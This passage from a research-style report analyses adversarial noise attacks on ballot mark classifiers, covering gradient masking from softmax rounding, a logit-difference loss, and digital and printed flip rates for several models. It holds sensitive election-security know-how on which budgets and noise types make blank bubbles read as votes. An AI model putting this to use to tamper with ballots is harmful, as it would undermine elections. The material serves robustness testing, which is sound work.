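At the other extreme, an l∞ budget of 255/255 lets the attacker set every pixel to any value, so they could replace a blank bubble with a picture of a filled one. Any model that can read ballots would then label it "marked". An attack with this budget should always succeed, so if it fails, something is wrong with the attack.

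### Why the standard attacks first failed

Mahmood and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, using APGD and cross-entropy. They had trained one version of the network on blank and filled bubbles only (Bubbles-trained) and another on artificial borderline marks as well (Combined-trained). Even when the attack's budget was unlimited, the Bubbles-trained version classified every attacked image correctly, and the Combined-trained version classified 64.4% of them correctly.

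The cause was rounding. The last layer of such a network produces two numbers, known as logits, one for "marked" and one for "blank". A function called softmax then turns these into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum:

p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

Backpropagation starts from the differences between these probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one. If the model gives the right label a probability of exactly 1, both differences are zero. Backpropagation then multiplies these zeros through every earlier layer, so the gradient is zero at all 2,000 pixels.

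In theory, softmax never outputs exactly 1, but it can on a computer, which stores numbers with limited precision. Mahmood and colleagues worked through one artificial mark for which ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.218 for "marked" and −48.582 for "blank". The gap of 97.8 makes the probability of "blank" e^−97.8, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³. The usual 32-bit format stores numbers at full precision only down to about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸. It can store smaller numbers, down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, with fewer digits, but software often treats them as zero. In Mahmood and colleagues' calculation, the probability came out as zero and the gradient vanished.

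A second mark that looked much the same gave logits of 18.516 and −18.059. The probability of "blank" was then about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the gradient was still nonzero. Its small size doesn't weaken an l∞ attack, because step 3 of PGD uses only the sign of each number. A gradient of 10⁻¹⁵ changes a pixel as much as a gradient of 1, but a gradient of exactly zero leaves the pixel unchanged because zero has no sign.

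To find out how common zero gradients were, Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that each model had classified correctly. They counted a gradient as zero only if its largest entry for the whole image was exactly zero. The table gives the counts at the first step. SimpleCNN is a small network with three convolutional layers.

| Model | Training images | Zero gradients, filled bubbles (of 500) | Zero gradients, blank bubbles (of 500) |
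|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Bubbles | 0 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | Combined | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Bubbles | 500 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Combined | 498 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Bubbles | 500 | 500 |
| ResNet-20 | Combined | 23 | 156 |

An attacker at the printer alters only blank bubbles, so the last column matters most for the Over attack. Of these three models, only ResNet-20 would have hindered such an attacker at the first step. SimpleCNN's zero gradients were all on filled bubbles. This fits the study's finding that APGD, with cross-entropy and an unlimited budget, fooled SimpleCNN on half of the images, presumably the blank ones.

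Blank and filled bubbles are so easy to tell apart that a network can become extremely confident about them. Training with cross-entropy adds to this confidence, because the loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the logits grows, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. Borderline marks make the task harder, which probably explains why the ResNet-20 trained on Combined had far fewer zero gradients.

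The zero-gradient problem can be worse on NVIDIA's graphics processors, where the software that Mahmood and colleagues used performs some calculations in a faster format that keeps 10 binary digits of a number's fraction instead of 23. They found that zero gradients also occur in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the faster format is not the only cause. They did not test 64-bit arithmetic, which can store numbers down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸ at full precision and would hold the probability in their example. Starting PGD from a random point can move an image away from a zero gradient, but they point out that the gradient may vanish again at a later step.

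### Masked gradients and real robustness

Gradient masking occurs when an attack fails because the gradient is useless, even though adversarial examples exist, so the model appears more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses against white-box attacks, all from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on gradients that attackers could not use. Modified attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The paper lists numerical instability, the problem in the ballot models, among the causes.

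They also described warning signs, several of which appear in the ballot results with cross-entropy. One is that an attack fails even with an unlimited budget, as on ResNet-20. Another is that a larger budget does not make the attack more successful. When Mahmood and colleagues increased the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 on the Combined-trained ResNet-20, robust accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7%. APGD's first steps grow with the budget, so they may have moved images into regions where the network was again completely confident and the gradient was zero.

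On the Bubbles-trained ResNet-20, the fast gradient sign method with an unlimited budget fooled the model on every image, while PGD and APGD fooled it on none, even though a single step should never beat repeated ones. This result is puzzling even as a case of gradient masking, because a gradient of exactly zero gives a one-step attack no direction either.

These signs can reveal masking, but their absence does not rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticize researchers who treat a defense as sound because it shows none of these signs. The same caution applies to any bubble classifier that appears to resist an attack.

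Rounding had misled researchers before. In 2016, a promising defense called defensive distillation made a network's logits much larger through the way it was trained. In Carlini and Wagner's example, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. The gradients became so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero, and existing attacks failed. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner shrank the inputs to softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack, which then succeeded on 96.4% of images.

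In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) ran PGD with cross-entropy on a defended model that classified small color photographs and measured a robust accuracy of 90.2%. They then divided the model's logits by a million, which changes none of its decisions, and ran PGD again. Robust accuracy fell to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step size.

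In all these cases, someone had modified the model to resist attack. Mahmood and colleagues trained their ballot models without any defense, and write that to the best of their knowledge they are the first to observe gradient masking in models trained this way. The rounding mechanism was already known from the work on distillation. If their claim is right, the new finding is that an easy task can produce gradient masking by accident, so a manufacturer could test a bubble classifier with standard attacks and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

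### A loss that keeps its gradient

The solution is to compute the loss directly from the logits, without softmax. Croce and Hein proposed such a loss in 2020, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It takes the logit of the correct label, subtracts the largest of the other logits, divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and reverses the sign. Because of the division, multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the loss.

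A mark classifier has only two labels, so there is no third-highest logit. Dividing by the gap between the two logits would not work either, because the loss would then equal −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero. Mahmood and colleagues therefore dropped the division and kept the rest:

loss = −(z_y − z_other)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label and z_other that of the wrong one. For the mark with logits 49.218 and −48.582, the loss is −97.8. The attack is designed to increase the loss, and the model gives the wrong label once the loss passes zero. Mahmood and colleagues note that this is effectively a version of a loss Carlini and Wagner used in their attacks.

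A little algebra shows why the new loss works. With two labels, the gradient of cross-entropy is

p_other × (gradient of z_other − gradient of z_y)

where p_other is the probability of the wrong label. The part in parentheses is exactly the gradient of the new loss. The two gradients therefore always point in the same direction, and the only difference is that cross-entropy multiplies the result by p_other. When the model is very confident, that factor rounds to zero and wipes out a perfectly good direction. The new loss does not have the factor, so the model's confidence cannot erase the gradient in this way.

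With perfect arithmetic, an l∞ attack would therefore take the same steps with either loss. Consistent with this, both losses gave the same robust accuracy at every budget on the support vector machine, which had no zero gradients. But the choice of loss mattered on ResNet-20, where an unlimited budget with the new loss reduced robust accuracy to zero for both versions of the network, and larger budgets no longer made the attack weaker.

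Croce and Hein included the division because, without it, extreme scaling of the logits could in principle still mask the gradient. Mahmood and colleagues dropped it and report that their simplified loss still worked as expected. This is not surprising in an l∞ attack, because the steps depend only on the signs of the gradient, which do not change when the logits are multiplied by a positive constant.

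Mahmood and colleagues also expect other researchers and manufacturers to encounter zero gradients in their own bubble classifiers. The 2026 follow-up study found weaker evidence of this problem than their prediction suggests. Before adopting the same two-class loss, it tried cross-entropy with an unlimited l∞ budget on six newly trained models. Robust accuracy fell to zero on five of them, including both versions of ResNet-20. The sixth, the Combined-trained version of CaiT, a large vision transformer (a newer type of network), still classified 1.7% of the images correctly after extensive tuning of the attack.

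A difference in training may explain why the problem mostly disappeared. Mahmood and colleagues trained ResNet-20 without weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights, whereas the 2026 study applied a small one. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) notes that gradients may vanish when weights grow without limit. The 2026 study also used different training images and adjusted an attack's settings whenever the attack failed at the largest budget. Neither study tested these explanations separately, so it is hard to predict whether a particular manufacturer's classifier would have zero gradients. A tester who uses the two-class loss from the start does not need to predict this.

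## Experiments on digital images

Mahmood and colleagues used a loss that kept its gradient, so they could measure how much noise each of their models withstood. They and the researchers in the 2026 study attacked digital images before printing anything. This is the easiest setting for an attacker, because every pixel reaches the model exactly as the attack computed it.

### The bubble images

The 2025 experiments used the UConn Voter Center's *Voting Bubbles with Swatches*, a public set of images cut from scans of Connecticut ballots. It contains 42,679 bubbles, of which 35,429 are blank and 7,250 were filled in by hand. The Bubbles-trained models were trained on these images alone, while the Combined-trained models were also trained on 423,703 "swatches", computer-generated patches of random noise. Every swatch reflects the same amount of light, but the noise falls in different places.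 The researchers designed the swatches to be close to the threshold at which an older scanner with light sensors switches between reading a bubble as blank and as filled, and they used such a scanner to label them.

Swatches, which no voter would draw, outnumber real bubbles by about ten to one in the 2025 Combined set. Accuracy on this set therefore mostly measures how well a model imitates that scanner on noise, and is a poor measure of how well it identifies a voter's intent.

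The 2026 study used a replacement, UConn Voter Center's *Voting Bubbles with Marginal Marks* (2026). Instead of swatches, it has pen rests, checks, crosses and two kinds of scribble, which software drew onto images of blank bubbles. In the January release, the training images comprise 28,589 real bubbles and 14,090 synthetic marks. Another 7,137 bubbles and 3,515 synthetic marks are for validation, which means testing a model on images it did not learn from. (The training total is also 42,679, but it counts a different mix of images from the 2025 figure.)

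The researchers labeled pen rests "blank" and the other synthetic marks "marked". They also reviewed 100 examples of each type by hand and relabeled some checks and crosses as blank because they were too faint or ambiguous. These labels are closer to what an election official would decide than the swatch labels are. But the set has no bubbles that a voter filled and then crossed out, one of the two kinds of mark on which the threshold rule failed in Barretto and colleagues' test.

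### The models and their accuracy without attack

The simplest of Mahmood and colleagues' six models is the linear support vector machine (SVM). SimpleCNN, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, listed from fewest to most trained values. VGG-16 stacks many layers of small pattern detectors, and ResNet-20 has extra connections that let information skip layers. Twins and CaiT are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to compare. CaiT divides a bubble into 80 patches of 5 by 5 pixels. The 2026 study kept four of the six designs and retrained them on the new images.

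In both studies, every model labeled at least 99.8% of blank and filled bubbles correctly, except the 2025 SVM trained on the Combined set, which labeled 91.7% correctly. The table gives accuracy on the Combined validation images, which are harder to classify.

| Model | Trained values | 2025, Bubbles-trained | 2025, Combined-trained | 2026, Bubbles-trained | 2026, Combined-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
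| SVM | 2,001 | 78.9% | 59.5% | 90.3% | 97.8% |
| SimpleCNN | 28,818 | 77.8% | 91.7% | – | – |
| ResNet-20 | 568,033 | 78.6% | 90.9% | 91.6% | 99.7% |
| VGG-16 | 14.7 million | 78.6% | 93.0% | 92.5% | 99.7% |
| Twins | 56.1 million | 78.5% | 93.6% | – | – |
| CaiT | 56.7 million | 78.6% | 92.0% | 89.9% | 99.6% |

Models trained only on clean bubbles did badly on borderline marks, and these percentages overstate how well they did. Most images in the 2025 set are labeled "blank", and the scores of about 79% are consistent with calling nearly every swatch blank. The same models scored only 53% to 58% on the training images, where the researchers had balanced the two labels. In the 2026 set, two-thirds of the validation images are ordinary bubbles, and all the Bubbles-trained models classified every one correctly. This implies an accuracy of 69% to 77% on the synthetic marks alone.

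The Combined-trained models are the more realistic targets because any learned classifier in a real scanner would have to train on marginal marks, such as checks, crosses and pen rests. A manufacturer could not sell a scanner that misread a quarter of these marks, which Bajcsy and colleagues describe as a ubiquitous problem and a common source of dispute in elections.

The increase from 93.6% for the best 2025 model to more than 99% for three of the 2026 models is largely due to the change of images. Crosses and scribbles have shapes that a network can learn, while the swatches were random noise at the limit of what a scanner could tell apart. Crosses were still the hardest of the new marks. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 each misread 28 of 703, and CaiT misread 39. The SVM misread 171, almost a quarter, despite its overall score of 97.8%. It uses one fixed weight per pixel, so it cannot recognize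 two crossing strokes independently of their position.

Accuracy on real ballots can be higher still, because most voters follow the instructions. *Ballot Tabulation Using Deep Learning* (2023), a separate project, reports accuracy of up to 99.984% on ballots from two real election datasets. A network that compares a marked ballot with its blank template also reduced the number of missed votes.

### How the researchers ran the attacks

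For each model, Mahmood and colleagues picked 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles that the model had classified correctly, then ran APGD with the l∞ norm at six budgets. The 2026 researchers also started from 1,000 images, half of them blank. They ran six attacks on eight models at six budgets each, for a total of 288 combinations.

The tested classifiers are research models, and a manufacturer's own classifier could be weaker or stronger. The digital tests also leave out printing and scanning, which can destroy faint noise.

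In both studies, every attack started from a clean bubble. This matches the threat from a compromised printer, but the results do not show what happens when a voter rests a pen in an altered bubble, or how little noise would turn an existing stray mark into a vote.

The tests also favored the attacker because the software fitted new noise to each scan. In a real attack, a printer would put the same noise on thousands of ballots, and scans of blank bubbles differ slightly from one another. The digital results do not show how well noise made for one scan works on another.

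### What a robust accuracy of 0.500 means

Many of the robust accuracies are close to 0.500, usually because the attack worked on every blank bubble and on no filled one. Half of the 1,000 starting images are blank, so this pattern gives a robust accuracy of exactly 0.500. An attacker at the printer needs only the blank bubbles to be classified as marked, so this result is as useful to them as a robust accuracy of zero.

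Mahmood and colleagues confirmed this interpretation by testing blank bubbles separately. At a budget of 16/255, all six Combined-trained models misread every blank bubble. The 2026 researchers likewise report that, at a given budget, models commonly fail on all Over attacks but resist all Under attacks.

The table shows robust accuracy under the l∞ attack at 8/255 and 16/255, which Mahmood and colleagues judged to be the largest perturbations people would not notice on a screen and on paper, respectively.

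| Model | Study | Bubbles-trained, 8/255 | Bubbles-trained, 16/255 | Combined-trained, 8/255 | Combined-trained, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 2025 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| SVM | 2026 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| SimpleCNN | 2025 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.500 |
| ResNet-20 | 2025 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | 2026 | 0.493 | 0.219 | 0.002 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 2025 | 0.137 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.495 |
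| VGG-16 | 2026 | 0.302 | 0 | 0.257 | 0 |
| Twins | 2025 | 0.828 | 0.282 | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT | 2025 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| CaiT | 2026 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.500 |

If only blank bubbles flip, the share of them that flip is twice the difference between the figure and 1. SimpleCNN's figure of 0.824 would then mean that 35% of altered blank bubbles were read as votes. But when Mahmood and colleagues tested blank bubbles alone, the same model misread 55% of them at that budget. They do not explain the difference, so figures between 0.5 and 1 are best treated as rough.

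Blank bubbles are probably misclassified first because a Combined-trained model must classify faint marks as votes. Its decision boundary must therefore lie close to blank paper, so a little noise is enough to cross it. An attack that makes a filled bubble register as blank must counteract a whole oval of ink while changing each pixel by only a few gray levels. ResNet-20 and Twins were so fragile that the attack succeeded in this direction too.

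Mahmood and colleagues also trained four of the models on color images and saw no meaningful change in the overall pattern. At budgets up to 32/255, the color models trained on Combined were about as robust as the gray ones or less robust, except for ResNet-20.

### Six kinds of noise

The 2026 study compared the l∞ attack with five others. Each attack used the budget at which the study's expert panel had judged the perturbations too faint to notice. The table shows robust accuracy for the four Combined-trained models.

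| Attack and budget | SVM | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, 16/255 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| l2, 2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.498 |
| l1, 20 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| l0, 1 pixel | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| l0 with l∞ limit, 20 pixels by up to 64/255 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.537 | 0.997 |
| l0 with local-variation limit, 1 pixel | 1.000 | 0.558 | 0.500 | 0.930 |

The 2026 researchers conclude that the l2 attack was the most effective digitally on these models, sometimes tied with others. Its lead is tiny, and on CaiT it is only one image in 1,000 over l1 and two over l∞. The first three attacks appear to have flipped nearly every blank bubble on all four models. They differ only in how many filled bubbles they flipped, so they are tied for the Over attack.

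Smaller budgets show the differences between models more clearly, and the most effective type of noise depends on the model. An l1 budget of 2, enough to turn two white pixels black, lowered VGG-16's score to 0.533 and ResNet-20's to 0.499 but did not affect the SVM or CaiT. An l∞ budget of 4/255 lowered the SVM's score to 0.500, while VGG-16 still scored 0.914. Apparently, VGG-16 relies heavily on a few pixels, while the SVM relies on many.

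The most extreme attack changed one pixel out of 2,000. With the local-variation limit, it reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 0.500, which suggests that it could make the model classify any of the blank test bubbles as a vote. On a scanner that measures average shading over the same image, one black pixel would raise the reading by 0.05 percentage points.

The results for the plain one-pixel attack make the models look safer than they are. This attack may change its pixel by any amount, so it can make every change that the version with the local-variation limit can make, and it should succeed on at least as many images. But on ResNet-20 it succeeded on 2 images and the limited version succeeded on 442, so the plain attack must have missed adversarial examples. It ran for fewer than half as many steps on this model, which may be the reason.

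### Whether training on marginal marks makes attacks easier

Mahmood and colleagues argue that training on borderline marks makes a model easier to fool. When a model is trained only on blank and filled bubbles, its dividing line can fall anywhere in the wide gap between them. Borderline marks fill that gap and force the line closer to one side, so an attacker needs less noise to cross it. In their results, five of the six models were easier to fool after training on the Combined set, which includes borderline marks, than after training on the Bubbles set, which does not. The exception was VGG-16, whose robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0.137 after training on Bubbles and 1.000 after training on Combined. They tentatively attribute this to the VGG design, since other researchers have found that VGG models respond unusually to attacks.

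The 2026 results support the general claim but cast doubt on that explanation. If the design alone had caused the exception, the exception should have appeared again with the new images. Instead, the Combined-trained VGG-16 was slightly easier to fool at 8/255 than the Bubbles-trained one, scoring 0.257 against 0.302. Across all six attacks at the panel's budgets, no Combined-trained model outperformed its Bubbles-trained counterpart by more than three images in 1,000.

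Whether VGG-16 is safer when trained on Bubbles or on Combined depends on the kind of noise. Under an l2 attack with a budget of 1, the Bubbles-trained model misread every image, while the Combined-trained model still scored 0.880.

In the 2025 comparison, the two versions of ResNet-20 differed in more than their training images. Mahmood and colleagues trained the Bubbles version for 20 passes through the data and the Combined version for 300, at a much lower learning rate. In the 2026 study, the main settings were the same for both versions of CaiT and for both versions of VGG-16. CaiT provides the clearest evidence for the claim, because the l∞ attack at 16/255 had no effect on the Bubbles-trained version but made the Combined-trained one misclassify the blank bubbles. Each study reports only one trained model for each combination, so it is unknown how much the figures would vary if the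 researchers repeated the training.

A classifier that resists one kind of noise can still be vulnerable to another. The Bubbles-trained CaiT resisted the l∞ attack completely at 16/255, but an l1 attack with a budget of 20 reduced its accuracy to 0.496. Only the Bubbles-trained SVM resisted all six attacks at the panel's budgets. It may work like a darkness threshold, because the simplest way for a linear model to separate filled bubbles from blank ones is to add up the ink. If so, it has the same weakness as a threshold, and it did misread many of the synthetic marks. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that manufacturers cannot trade accuracy on marginal marks for resistance to attack.

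### Whether larger models are safer

Mahmood and colleagues found that more complex models did not consistently resist single-step attacks better, contrary to an argument they cite from Madry and colleagues. At 8/255, CaiT classified every attacked image correctly and Twins none, although these were their two largest Combined-trained models and both have about 56 million trained values. SimpleCNN, with fewer than 29,000, did far better than Twins or ResNet-20.

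The models ranked differently in the 2026 study, but the ranking was no more favorable to large models. At the same budget, CaiT and the SVM scored almost the same, at 0.501 and 0.500, although CaiT is more than 28,000 times as large. ResNet-20 and VGG-16, both between them in size, did worse. Retraining also changed the results greatly. The Combined-trained CaiT resisted every attack at 8/255 in 2025, but the retrained 2026 version misread nearly all the blank bubbles.

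These comparisons show that a manufacturer can't make a classifier safe simply by choosing a bigger one. Size may still have an effect, but the models also differ in design and training, and neither study isolated size by training one design at several sizes on the same images.

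## Experiments on printed and scanned bubbles

An attacker at a ballot printer doesn't control the exact pixels that reach the mark classifier, because printing and scanning both change the altered image. In the two ballot studies, these steps removed nearly all of the adversarial noise's effect on some models and very little of it on others.

### What paper does to faint noise

A monochrome laser printer has only black toner. To imitate gray, it prints tiny black dots with white paper between them, a technique called dithering. The printer that Mahmood and colleagues used prints 1,200 dots per inch, and their bubble images have 200 pixels per inch. The printer therefore has a square of 6 by 6 dots, or 36 dots, with which to imitate each pixel. To darken a white pixel by 16/255, it would need

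36 × 16/255 ≈ 2.3 dots

A printer can only print whole dots. A change of 4/255 would need about half a dot, so the printer must leave some pixels white and make others too dark. Real printing is less exact than this calculation because toner spreads on the paper.

The scanner then measures the page on its own grid of pixels, which never lines up perfectly with the original one, so each scanned pixel mixes light from several printed ones. *Low-Cost Anti-Copying 2D Barcode by Exploiting Channel Noise Characteristics* (2020) lists the typical distortions of printing and scanning as changes in intensity, scaling, rotation and low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail. *Face morphing detection in the presence of printing/scanning and heterogeneous image sources* (2019) compares a digital photograph with its printed and scanned copy and finds fine details noticeably weaker in the copy. This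 loss could weaken the attack because adversarial noise can consist largely of fine detail, with neighboring pixels changing by different amounts.

### Earlier tests on paper

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and ran an image classifier on the results. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that stopped working after being printed and photographed. At a budget of 16/255, the rate was 12.5% for the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. It was 40.4% for an attack that takes many small steps, and 72.2% for a similar attack that targeted the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

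Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler noise, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. When they applied individual distortions by computer, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the adversarial examples, but blur, random noise and image compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of those made with repeated steps. APGD, the main attack on bubbles, also takes many small steps, so these results suggest that printing and scanning would badly damage its noise.

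*Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) recounts that researchers soon disagreed about whether such attacks worked under realistic conditions. Many of the physical attacks that worked used easily visible patterns, such as stickers on a stop sign. An attacker who alters ballots has to keep the bubbles looking empty, so those successes provide little evidence about whether attacks on ballots would work.

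### The denoiser

Mahmood and colleagues first printed and scanned bubbles without any adversarial noise. They used an HP office laser printer and a Fujitsu document scanner, corrected the scanner's tones with a calibration sheet, and aligned each page before cutting out the bubbles. The scanned bubbles were still darker and grainier than the originals, and the models classified them poorly. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 bubbles, half blank and half filled, for the four models in this test that were trained on Combined.

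| Model | Before printing | Printed and scanned | Printed and scanned, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 93.7% | 80.6% | 92.4% |
| SimpleCNN | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 76.4% | 99.6% |
| Twins | 100% | 85.5% | 100% |

Without any attack, SimpleCNN misclassified a quarter of the printed bubbles. Printing makes bubbles darker, so most of these errors were probably on blank ones. If all the errors were on blank bubbles, the model classified half of the blank bubbles as votes.

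To solve this problem, Mahmood and colleagues put a denoiser in front of each classifier, a small neural network meant to restore a scanned bubble to the way it looked before printing. They trained it on 10,000 pairs of images, each showing the same bubble before and after printing, and on 10,000 unprinted images that it had to leave unchanged. None of the training images contained adversarial noise. The denoiser lightened the bubbles and smoothed out the dots, but it also blurred the images.

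Printing and scanning also make other classifiers less accurate. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) tested eight programs that detect morphs, which are passport photographs blended from two or more people's faces. The programs had been trained only on digital images. Their average equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where missed morphs and false alarms are equally likely, rose from 11.00% to 41.85% after the images were printed and scanned, compared with 50% for random guessing.

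The drop on bubbles is probably larger than it would be in an election. The bubbles that Mahmood and colleagues printed were already scans of printed ballots, so the test printed and scanned each one a second time. A manufacturer would train its classifier on ballots that had been printed and scanned once, as voters' ballots would be, so its scanner might not need a denoiser.

This affects the attack results too, because the denoiser may remove adversarial noise. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that classifies photographs and cut its accuracy from 94.9% to zero. Dithering the attacked images to three tone levels per color and then blurring them restored accuracy to 89.0%, while blurring alone restored it to 88.6%. The images were entirely digital, so the result does not show the effect of printing, but it suggests that the denoiser's blur could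 account for much of the protection in the ballot experiments. Both ballot studies passed every attacked bubble through a denoiser, and neither reports how many would have flipped without one.

### Printed l∞ noise

To test the attack, Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned 500 blank bubbles with l∞ noise for each model and budget. They tested only Combined-trained models, because printed attacks on the Bubbles-trained versions did not work. The table gives robust accuracy. Because every bubble was blank, subtracting this figure from 1 gives the flip rate, the share of altered bubbles that the model reads as marked.

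| Model | No noise | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.848 | 0.984 | 0.226 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.136 | 0 | 0 |
| Twins | 1.000 | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.844 | 0.842 | 0.836 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.804 |
| SimpleCNN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| VGG-16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.812 |

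At 16/255, the largest budget that Mahmood and colleagues considered unnoticeable on paper, the digital attack flipped every blank bubble on all six models. After printing, the attack at the same budget flipped every bubble on the SVM and 86% on CaiT, but none on SimpleCNN or VGG-16.

The SVM result is less alarming than it looks, because no election office could use a scanner this inaccurate. With no attack, the model misread 15% of the printed blank bubbles, and 13% of them before printing. The SVM also did better with a little adversarial noise (0.984) than with none (0.848), probably because the attacks started from bubbles the model had classified correctly, while the unattacked sample included some it had misclassified.

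The CaiT results are better evidence of a working attack. The model read every printed bubble correctly without added noise, and its errors increased steadily with the perturbation budget.

The Twins result is harder to interpret. About 79 of the 500 bubbles flipped at 4/255, and almost the same number at 64/255, although the perturbation was 16 times as strong. If the perturbation had caused these errors, a stronger one should have caused more. A fault in printing or scanning, such as a badly aligned page, could produce this pattern. Mahmood and colleagues call the behavior unexpected and point out that their attack did not account for print noise. ResNet-20 misread 19 bubbles at 16/255 but only two at 32/255, so its 3.8% flip rate at 16/255 is also weak evidence.

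### Six kinds of printed noise

The follow-up study, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, tested printed bubbles on a larger scale. It used 1,000 bubbles for each combination of four models trained on the Combined dataset, six attacks and six budgets, for a total of 144,000 printed examples. Half of the starting bubbles were blank and half filled. The researchers mixed the two on each page because scanning a page of only blank bubbles caused problems with contrast enhancement. They also printed a black bar at the bottom of each page so that the scanner could set its brightness.

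They again used an HP laser printer, a Fujitsu scanner and a denoiser, but all three differed from those in the 2025 study. Accuracy on unattacked bubbles was much higher this time, between 93.6% and 97.2% even without the denoiser. The table shows robust accuracy with the denoiser at the expert panel's budgets.

| Noise and budget | SVM | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 | CaiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.994 |
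| l∞, 16/255 | 0.583 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.540 |
| l2, 2 | 0.552 | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.503 |
| l1, 20 | 0.603 | 0.708 | 0.971 | 0.501 |
| l0, 1 pixel | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| l0 with l∞ limit, 20 pixels by up to 64/255 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| l0 with local-variation limit, 1 pixel | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.963 |

These figures mix blank and filled bubbles, so estimating the flip rate requires an assumption. If all the errors were on blank bubbles, then

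flip rate = 2 × (1 − robust accuracy)

VGG-16 misclassified 292 of the 1,000 bubbles with l1 noise. If all 292 were among the 500 blank bubbles, the flip rate for blank bubbles was 58.4%.

The 2026 study does not report errors on printed bubbles separately for blank and filled ones, but its results at larger budgets support the assumption. As the budget grew, robust accuracy for the three networks usually fell to 0.500 and stayed there. In the digital tests, the same pattern indicated that only blank bubbles had flipped. The main exception was CaiT, whose robust accuracy fell as low as 0.198 at large l2 budgets. The SVM's accuracy also fell well below 0.500 at large budgets, so it must have misread filled bubbles too. At the panel's budgets, however, every figure is still above 0.500.

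The next table converts the results for the three most effective kinds of noise and adds the 2025 flip rates, which need no assumption.

| Model | l∞, 2025 | l∞, 2026 | l2, 2026 | l1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 86.4% | 92.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| SVM | 100% | 83.4% | 89.6% | 79.4% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 0% | 10.8% | 58.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 3.8% | 0% | 2.2% | 5.8% |

The two l∞ columns are very similar. The researchers had retrained the models on different images and changed the printer, scanner and denoiser, yet CaiT and the SVM were again very vulnerable, while ResNet-20 and VGG-16 resisted the attacks almost completely. This makes it less likely that either result came from a single unusual print run.

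Small flip rates are less reliable because the models also misread some printed bubbles that had not been attacked. ResNet-20 misread 29 bubbles with l1 noise and 24 with no noise. When the researchers altered 20 pixels by up to 4/255, the digital attack never fooled CaiT, but CaiT misread 93 of the 1,000 bubbles after printing. Raising the limit to 64/255 hardly changed the number of printed bubbles it misread. Something other than the adversarial noise probably caused most of these errors, as with Twins in the 2025 test.

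ResNet-20's resistance also depends on the exact l2 limit the panel set. Raising the limit from 2 to 3 increases the flip rate from 2% to 37% for ResNet-20 and from 11% to 75% for VGG-16. A slightly stronger printed signal could therefore make both models much more vulnerable.

### Why printing changes the ranking

The 2026 researchers conclude that l2 or l∞ noise is most effective on digital images, while l1 is most effective on paper, except against the SVM, where l2 works best. But the three kinds were almost equally effective on digital blank bubbles, and on paper l1 has a large advantage over l2 only against VGG-16. Against CaiT, l1 and l2 differ by two images in 1,000.

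The ranking of the models changed more. ResNet-20 was among the most fragile models in both studies' digital tests but among the most resistant when the bubbles were printed and scanned. CaiT had withstood more digital noise than ResNet-20 but was much more vulnerable in print.

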